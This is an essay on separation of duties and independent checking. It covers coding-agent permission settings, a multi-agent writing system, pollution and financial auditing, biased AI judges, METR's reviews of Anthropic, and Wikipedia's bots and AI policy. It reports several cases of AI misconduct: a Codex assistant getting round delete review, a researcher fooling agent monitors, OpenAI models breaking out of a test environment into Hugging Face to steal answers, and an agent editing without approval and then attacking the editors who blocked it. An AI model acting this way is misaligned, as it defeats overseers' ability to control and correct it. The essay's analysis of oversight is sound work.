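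Chen and colleagues applied the measure to 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI). They checked 599 sensitive actions, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords.

| Configuration | Actions possible | Possible for one party alone | Average parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
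| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode with an AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |

The names of the settings were a poor guide to their effects. Full access in Codex adds only two possible actions, but it removes the second party from 279 others. OpenCode's plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool, yet the agent can still change the same files by running commands. Gemini's reviewer leaves the list of possible actions unchanged but adds a required party to nearly all of them.

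Agents that start other agents mostly give them the same authority they have themselves. Each assistant that Codex launches has the same permissions as the original, so if it launches ten, each can perform the 318 unreviewed actions alone. Reviewers can also do more than review. In another Codex setting, an AI reviewer replaces the user and can carry out 134 of the actions by itself.

The study also helps explain why the sandbox mattered so much in Jing's tests. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's assistant could avoid a review of its delete commands by opening an approved command window and typing the same command there. This worked for files inside the project, where no other barrier applied, but the sandbox still blocked the deletion of files outside it until a second party agreed. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI in September 2026.

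Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts every required reviewer as a full separate party, even if the reviewer is careless or very similar to the agent under review. People accept most of the permission requests they see, and a reviewer that approves everything catches no errors. A system could therefore score 3 on this measure while its effective number of checkers is close to 1. Designers need to know both how many parties must agree and how often those parties are wrong together.

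### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic with different files

Giving similar agents different information can make them less alike. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes the Perseverance Composition Engine, a system that writes documents using several agents, all running versions of Claude 4.5. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator checks each claim in the draft against those sources. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, and scores the draft from 0 to 100.

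A draft has to pass both checks. If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, the draft goes back to the Composer before the Critic sees it. A draft that the Critic scores below 85 also goes back, with comments. Waites does not let the Critic see the sources because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the text fails to present it.

Human institutions use similar restrictions, but they usually rely on people to obey them. A journal can hide an author's name from a reviewer, but the reviewer may still look it up. The Critic has no tool for opening the source files, so its restriction holds whether or not it chooses to comply. *Federalist 48* found that the state constitutions lacked boundaries of this kind.

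Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 writing tasks, at an average cost of $0.29 each. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and judged 381 (52%) to be fabricated, meaning they contained at least one claim that the sources didn't support. Among 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's marks rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

In one case, Waites asked for a summary of a body of research but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes for the summary, and the Corroborator rejected them. On its third attempt, the Composer produced an accurate list of the papers, which the Critic scored at 28 because the assignment had asked for a summary. Although nobody had told the agents to refuse impossible tasks, on the fourth attempt the Composer refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives. The Critic scored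 that response at 85.

These results are less informative than they look. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the Corroborator could tell good documents from bad, but tossing a coin would produce a similar split. Someone would have to check a sample of the verdicts by hand to find out. "Fabricated" also covers true statements that the sources don't support. The Corroborator rejected six consecutive drafts about the system's own features, partly because the documentation was incomplete. The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because the system keeps revising a draft until the Critic's score reaches 85.

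There was no control group, so nobody knows whether the restrictions on access made any difference. All the agents came from one model family, and a person supervised the work throughout. The system also drafted the paper about itself from its own code and logs, under Waites's direction, so it had access to ideas about institutional design while producing some of the behaviour the paper describes. In the case of the impossible summary, the Critic praised the refusal as "institutional design working correctly". Waites mentions an earlier, similar refusal by an agent that had not seen those ideas, but accepts that neither case can establish the cause.

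The idea still deserves a proper test, because other research has found that a model can catch errors made by another copy of itself if it consults different material. Waites proposes comparing the full system with versions that lack particular restrictions. In the simplest comparison, the same model would write the same documents with the same number of reviews, but in half the runs every agent could open every file. People who didn't know which arrangement produced each document would count the unsupported claims that remained.

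## Auditing and the question of who pays the auditor

The Corroborator and the Critic in Waites's system work for the person who runs it, who can rewrite their instructions or ignore them. An audit brings in an outsider, who compares a sample of the records with a published standard and reports to someone other than the audited party, such as shareholders or a regulator. Sampling keeps the cost down and still makes it hard to hide much, provided the auditor picks the sample. If 200 of a company's 10,000 invoices are false, an auditor who checks 100 at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

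Auditing doesn't help if the auditor would rather find nothing. In most audit markets, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of this arrangement by changing it for about half of 473 factories in Gujarat, India.

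### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The court included safeguards meant to keep auditors competent and honest. Auditors need technical qualifications and a certificate that the regulator renews every two years. They can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they can lose the certificate for filing false reports.

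But the factory still hired and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to put a random half of the factories under a different system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom the factory could not replace with a more lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

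In the second year the researchers added pay for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The auditors now had independent incentives, meaning rewards that do not depend on the party being checked or on the verdict that party wants.

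At the end of the second year, the colleges also made a direct comparison possible by repeating measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might do so.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
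| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false passes by about 80%. The last two rows show how the auditors had been cheating. Under the old system, nearly three-quarters of their readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, though few of the true values did. They had apparently chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Under the reformed system, 39% of readings still fell in that range, well above the true share, so some auditors went on inventing readings even when their pay depended on accuracy.

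About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed factories was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others little reason to. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their extreme readings are capped.

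### Which part of the reform worked

Factories were randomly assigned to the new system, so the experiment is strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more honest. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the parts. There were too few factories to test the parts separately.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported differently depending on which system a factory was in. Firms like these were 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a reformed factory. This rules out the explanation that better auditors had signed up for the new system. The higher fee may have helped auditors afford to be honest, but it can't be the whole explanation either. It averaged 21,000 rupees more than the old one, while taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them,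 so a typical auditor could still have made more money by cheating if nobody had checked.

The evidence that pay for accuracy had a separate effect is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began. However, anything else that changed for those auditors at the start of the second year could also have caused the jump. The repeat visits may have had their own effect too, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had recently rechecked one of their factories.

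Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, the factory will choose a lenient one. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, nobody will take the measurements. And without repeat visits, a generous fee is just extra money for the auditor, who may share it with the factory. This reasoning is plausible, but it is economic theory that the experiment didn't test.

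The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Two years may also have been too short for the colleges' staff to start taking bribes from the auditors. A permanent system would need protection against such bribes.

### Enron and the honest auditor

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had a more valuable name to protect than a small pollution auditor, but that did not make it careful enough when it audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several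 years of profits by almost $600 million, and it soon went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed within a year.

Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

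Auditors such as Andersen's can approve bad accounts without meaning to deceive anyone. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that the usual problem is unconscious bias. Accounting leaves a lot to judgement, such as whether a customer will ever pay a bill. People with a stake in the answer tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour without noticing, and an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a stake. Refusing to approve the accounts also means quarrelling now with people the auditor knows, to prevent a loss that investors the auditor will never meet might suffer later. Threatening punishment does little to correct this bias, because the auditors already believe they are being honest. Bazerman and colleagues therefore want to remove the stake, for instance by giving auditors fixed terms during which the client can't dismiss them.

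The Gujarat results fit this only in part. An auditor who writes down a reading that nobody took knows it is false, and the firms that worked under both systems could evidently report honestly when that was profitable. But pollution readings come from instruments and leave less room for self-deception than accounts do. The reform also weakened the tie between auditor and factory while changing how auditors were paid, so it would have reduced unconscious bias as well. The experiment shows that much of the bias in that market responded to incentives, but it is weaker evidence about auditors whose work requires interpretation.

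### A checker with no fee and no career

Training can bias an AI auditor in favor of those it audits, even though it lacks the motives Bazerman and colleagues describe, such as hoping to keep a client or fearing a quarrel. If developers trained the model partly on the approval of the agents or companies it audits, it would learn to write favorable reports, much as a lenient audit firm in Gujarat learned what its clients wanted.

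The company that runs the auditing model also has a stake in the result, and it can try several AI judges and report only the most favourable verdict. Suppose each judge wrongly approves a bad product 20% of the time. If the company tries five independent judges, the chance that at least one approves the product is 67% (1 − 0.8^5), even though none of them is biased. The research agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did something similar when they gave too much weight to the most favourable of their reviewing tools. Random assignment would work here as it did in Gujarat, if someone other than the company chose the judge and published the verdict whatever it was.

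Paying auditors for accuracy also has an equivalent in training, but it requires someone to know the right answer. Repeating a measurement works for code that an independent program can rerun. For other work, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from Rahman (2012), in which the auditor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. This would be hard to arrange in a dye factory but is easy with AI output, because an operator can plant known errors for the auditor to find, as long as they look like real ones. A journal for agents could test its reviewers the same way.

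### Judges that favour their own kind

AI auditors can be biased without a motive. Researchers had already found that models favour their own output, so several public leaderboards don't let a model grade itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether a judge also favours models similar to itself, which would make that precaution insufficient.

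They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone would not inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so frequent agreement proves little. An existing measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option.

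Nine AI judges then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers could check the marks against the same models' scores on a multiple-choice version. In one example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model got 41%.

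The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across all judges. Accuracy explains much of this, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. The effect of similarity was generally larger for small judges.

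Some of this apparent favour may come from shared mistakes, since a judge will pass any mistake that it would make itself. Instructions can't easily remove that bias, because the judge doesn't recognise these mistakes as mistakes. Giving the judge other evidence to use, like the court records in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, may help more.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which matches the finding of Kim and colleagues' leaderboard survey. All nine judges date from 2024, so the bias may be larger or smaller in today's models, but Hossain and colleagues' tests showed that the shared errors behind it persist in leading 2026 models. An operator who wants an independent audit should compare the candidates' past mistakes with those of the model under audit, rather than simply pick another company's model.

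Developers already ask models to review documents about the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of its Claude models, includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may well catch mistakes, but it should not count as an outside opinion.

### When the audited party controls the evidence

Outsiders also review these risk reports. The most active is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR sees only what the developer agrees to show it, whereas the colleges' staff in Gujarat could turn up at a factory and take their own samples. METR also needs the developer's permission to publish some of what it sees.

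*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

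The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had no way of knowing that it was too reassuring.

A reviewer can still learn a lot from a document alone. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in an internal survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to prove much. They accepted the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

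Auditors can find other weaknesses only by working inside a company. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had, so current models would find the same trick very hard.

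METR asked for more access after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

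METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of such incidents, or at least review them in depth. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Granting these requests would give investigators the right to choose their own sample, which financial auditors take for granted. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

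Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. It also set conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

The results came out in November, and they show that an auditor may be allowed to see evidence it can't publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed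 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The disagreement is useful to know about, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

A month before METR's new access began, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

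METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. They don't fully answer the concern about friendships, because Bazerman and colleagues describe a bias that honest people fail to notice in themselves. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, so METR is in much the same position as an auditor who can lose the client. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator or a common fund could pay the evaluators and assign them to developers at random, and that a second evaluator could repeat a random part of the work. This would require more competent evaluators than exist today, and a government willing to make developers give them access.

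Even a perfectly independent evaluator of AI would lack the clear standards that auditors in Gujarat had, such as the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Developers' claims are too general for anyone to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

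Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, therefore thinks outside investigators should for now act more like scientists than auditors, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then check the evaluators' reasoning, and a developer would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. The Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, although METR did not release the prompts it used in the analysis. The November assessment fell further short because most of its best evidence was blacked out.

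## Wikipedia: editors and bots correcting one encyclopedia

In contrast to METR's redacted assessment, Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, keeps almost everything public. An article's history holds its earlier versions, with the account that saved each one, the time and usually a short comment explaining the change. Administrators hide some old versions, for example those containing libel or copied text. They hid about 55,000 edits in 2010.

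Volunteers have run bots on Wikipedia since 2002. These programs edit without a person approving each change, and most are much simpler than today's AI agents. Wikipedia has a long public record of people and bots correcting each other's work.

### From an insult to the Arbitration Committee

Suppose someone replaces the first paragraph of an article about a small town with an insult to its mayor. When they press save, a filter checks the edit against conditions that editors have written and may block it. If it doesn't, the insult goes live at once. ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot, may undo the edit within a minute. If the bot misses it, volunteers who patrol recent changes may find it with programs such as Huggle and STiki, which pick out suspicious edits and let a person undo one with a click or two. Anyone with the article on their watchlist, a personal list of articles to follow, can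 also see the change.

An insult rarely gets further than this, but a claim that the mayor took bribes might, because editors can reasonably disagree about whether the sources support it. They are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. If they keep undoing each other's edits instead, an administrator, a volunteer given extra powers by other editors, can block their accounts or lock the page. The hardest disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, which works somewhat like a supreme court but rules mainly on editors' behavior and leaves article content to the editors.

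The system is practical because undoing damage usually takes less work than doing it. A vandal has to write something, while a patroller only has to restore an earlier version from the page's history. The history also makes it safe to let strangers overrule each other, because almost anything they do can be reversed. If a patroller removes a good paragraph, anyone can put it back and look through the patroller's other edits for similar mistakes.

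But someone has to know that the new version is wrong before restoring the old one. Changing a birth year from 1847 to 1874 takes seconds, and so does changing it back, but finding out which is right may take an afternoon in a library. An edit stays if nobody removes it, so the checks are in series, in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. If each person who follows an article has a 30% chance of catching a false date, the date has only a 3% chance of getting past ten followers (0.7^10) but a 70% chance of getting past one.

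### How ClueBot NG decides

ClueBot NG uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Its examples are edits that people have already classified. The network scores each new edit by how much it resembles vandalism, and the bot undoes the edits with the highest scores.

The cut-off depends on how many mistakes Wikipedia's editors will tolerate. The operators choose a false-positive rate, the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly undo, and the bot then catches as much vandalism as it can within that limit. During a trial in November 2010 the limit was 0.25%. In the trial discussion, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a participant said this rate was generally accepted in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. The bot's maintainers have also given figures for a looser limit of 1% and for the stricter 0.1% they later chose. For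 a batch of 10,000 edits, of which 1,000 are vandalism, the three limits would give the following results.

| Limit on false positives | Vandalism undone | Good edits wrongly undone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 9 |
| 0.25% | More than 500 | About 23 |
| 1% | 550 | 90 |

Raising the limit from 0.1% to 0.25% catches at least 100 more bad edits, but also mistakenly catches about 14 more good ones. Raising it again to 1% catches fewer than 50 more bad edits and about 67 more good ones. These figures come from the bot's maintainers and may describe different versions of it, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why nobody would want the 1% limit.

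The strict 0.1% limit makes sense even though the bot lets 60% of vandalism through. Patrollers and editors using watchlists can catch the bad edits it misses, but a good edit that it wrongly removes may have only its author to defend it.

### Four outages

ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for between a few days and a few weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated the outages as a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers didn't arrange. If the bot mattered, Wikipedia should have got worse during the outages.

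While the bot was down, the time taken to revert an edit almost doubled. Editors reverted a significantly smaller share of edits during that time, but they eventually caught up. According to The Signpost's *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), a summary in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, bots made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the edit, and no other tool made those early reverts during the outages.

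So the bot mostly made corrections faster, and people were a slow but apparently complete backup. A second copy of ClueBot NG would have been a worse backup, because it would have shared the first one's faults.

The evidence comes from only four outages, and volunteers may be willing to do a bot's work for a few weeks but not for years. The study also measured reverts, so it could not count damage that nobody noticed, with or without the bot. The doubled delay also harms people who read an article before it is corrected.

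### Did the bots fight each other?

Bots also undo the work of other bots. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted these reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, compared with 3 times for human editors reverting each other. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The researchers blamed the conflicts on the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think*, described the long conflicts as a sign that people were not spotting problems early enough.

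Bots edit far more than people do, so the figure of 105 is less alarming than it sounds. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, raised the more basic objection that a revert need not be a disagreement. One of their examples concerns a redirect, a page that sends readers from one title to another. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and the only disagreement was between the two editors over the spacing, but in the database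 this looks like one bot reverting another.

To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 bot-on-bot reverts to articles in seven languages up to the end of 2016, and classified them mainly by the comments that bots leave with their edits. Of these reverts, 95.8% involved redirects or links between language editions. Half of the reverted edits had stood for at least 62 days, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

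In one real conflict between bots, Mathbot kept adding links in a long form to its lists of mathematical topics, and FrescoBot kept shortening them, for two and a half years. In 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair and label the deletions "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT kept restoring the deleted parts, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages.

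The reply makes a convincing case that conflict is rare. Geiger and Halfaker are long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, but they published their data and code, so sceptics can check the classification. Its weak point is that they relied on the bots' comments, which can be false, as CyberBot II's label shows. They guarded against this by inspecting random samples of the edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues still have a point about delay, since it took a long time for anyone to notice Mathbot and FrescoBot. But they also say that the conflicts they observed had probably ended by 2013, when a shared database took over the links between language editions.

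An operator watching a large group of AI agents could easily make both mistakes. A count of how often agents undo each other's work is of little use unless the operator knows what each agent was trying to do, and an agent's own description of an action is weak evidence of what it did.

### Permission, an owner and a way to stop

Wikipedia's editors had already identified and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. The English edition's bot policy helps explain this. It requires anyone who wants to run a bot to state precisely what it will do and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, usually allows a short trial first, during which the operator must review the edits and repair any mistakes. Approval covers only the task in the request, so the operator of a bot called Addbot filed a 32nd request to remove links that the shared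 database had made redundant. Addbot then undid 146,614 edits by other bots in about three weeks, with no major objections, because the editors concerned had agreed to it beforehand.

Every bot has a named human operator, who must answer questions about it and repair any damage it does. An operator who ignores complaints can lose approval for the bot. When several editors complained that CyberBot II was deleting references, its developer switched it off, fixed the bug and posted a note explaining the error. The editors didn't have to work out the cause themselves, because they could ask the developer.

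The policy also limits speed. A bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and should do non-urgent work slowly enough for people to review it. A faulty bot running at that limit could still make 1,200 bad edits in an hour.

That makes it important that any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Administrators are likely to block an unapproved bot without discussion. Some operators also add a switch that other editors can use, such as a page that the bot checks for instructions, though the policy only suggests this. A block is more dependable than a switch because it acts on the account and doesn't rely on the bot to follow instructions. Jing's tests of AI agents also favoured limits outside the model.

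Bots can do only certain kinds of work alone. They undo obvious vandalism, repair links and redirects, and add or remove standard notices. They normally may not correct spelling without supervision, because nobody can anticipate every quotation or unusual name that looks like a mistake. Bots also make mistakes when they remove vandalism, but the community has accepted a known error rate for that task. People decide what an article should say, what its title should be and whom to block. For example, ClueBot NG can file a report on the page for reporting vandals, but an administrator decides what to do about it. Another bot then removes the report.

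### Newcomers who leave and hoaxes that stay

Easy reverts can also harm good newcomers. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) summarises a study in which Halfaker and colleagues found that the share of newcomers worth keeping had not changed since 2006, but a growing share of them had work reverted in their first session. The article attributes much of this to bots and to tools such as Huggle and Twinkle, which editors built to make rejecting bad contributions as easy as possible. Nearly 40% of new editors were still active a year later before 2005, compared with only 12% to 15% after 2007.

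It's plausible that the tools drove people away, but the timing doesn't prove it. Wikipedia was also adding rules that newcomers could break, and it had fewer obvious gaps for them to fill. An experienced editor who loses a good paragraph knows how to restore it and where to complain, but a newcomer may conclude that nobody wants their help. Wikipedia then loses someone who might have spent years checking other people's edits. A limit on false positives doesn't capture this loss, because a wrong revert counts the same whether or not the author comes back.

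The opposite failure is a false article that stays up for years. From 2007 to 2012 the English Wikipedia had a long article on the Bicholim conflict, a 17th-century war between Portugal and the Maratha Empire that never took place. A volunteer reviewer had rated it a "good article". Editors deleted it after one of them looked for the books it cited and found they didn't exist. On the Chinese edition, one user spent about a decade inventing medieval Russian history in more than 200 articles, and used extra accounts to make it seem that other editors supported the work. A novelist exposed the hoax in 2022 after trying to learn more about a silver mine it described.

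Filters, bots and patrollers mostly judge an edit by its appearance and by who made it. Both hoaxes were fluent articles with footnotes, so they did not look like vandalism, and few readers knew the subjects well enough to question them. In a journal for agents, copies of one AI agent could act much as the extra accounts did on the Chinese edition. Nobody knows how many such hoaxes remain undetected.

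### AI-written text and an uninvited agent

Writing a convincing hoax used to take patience and some skill. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, anyone has been able to produce a fluent article with footnotes in a minute, and many people do so without meaning to deceive anyone. Researchers at Princeton found that about 5% of 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated. By 2025, one volunteer who reviewed new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

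The problem with AI-written text on Wikipedia is mostly accuracy. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia, saw more and more text with signs of AI use in the first half of 2025. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its account of that year, treats such text as acceptable if it is accurate, because other editors can easily fix the style. But the cited sources often did not support the text, and an editor has to read them to find that out. Particle News' *English Wikipedia bans AI-written article text with narrow exceptions* reports the complaint that bots can post in seconds while cleaning up after them takes hours. Wikipedia's other defences rely on bad edits taking less effort to fix than to make, which is no longer true for this kind of edit.

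The English edition's first major response, in August 2025, was to speed up deletion. Deleting an article normally involves a discussion of about a week, but the new rule let editors nominate suspected AI-generated articles for immediate deletion. Typical grounds include invented references, or leftover phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", which show that nobody read the text before posting it. A later guideline told editors not to generate new articles from scratch with AI, but it did not bar AI-written additions to existing articles.

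The German edition went further. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, its editors banned text that a language model had written or edited, in discussions as well as in articles. Repeat offenders can be permanently blocked. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* quotes an objection that the ban was "well-intentioned" but unenforceable without a way to detect AI text.

In early March 2026, an AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles on the English Wikipedia. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent wrote on its blog that it had instructions to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval.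 Wikipedia already required bots to be approved, and it blocked the agent for creating articles without approval. The agent then published a series of blog posts criticising the editors involved.

One editor had also tried a different kind of emergency stop, a piece of text meant to shut down any agent running on Anthropic's Claude models when the agent read it. It didn't work, and the agent described it as an attempt at manipulation. That was a reasonable conclusion, since developers want agents to ignore strange instructions on web pages. A stop signal that anyone can post in an article is hard to tell apart from an attack. The block avoided this problem because it didn't depend on how the agent interpreted it.

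Later that month the English edition adopted a stricter rule against using language models to write or rewrite article text. Editors may still use models to translate articles from other editions. They may also use them to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that it was a response to both people and agents, and that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

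Enforcement still depends mainly on people. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* notes that the new policy did not specify how editors would enforce it. AI-writing detectors are unreliable, and Particle News reports that moderators should not punish anyone for style alone, since some people's own writing resembles AI text. More than 200 volunteers have signed up to a clean-up project, according to The Decoder. Wikipedia has also added automatic filters. One, introduced in December 2025, checks for signs of AI-generated text, and another, from September 2026, checks for references that may have come from a chatbot. Since late September, the English edition has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data left by a chatbot, and the other editions followed in October.

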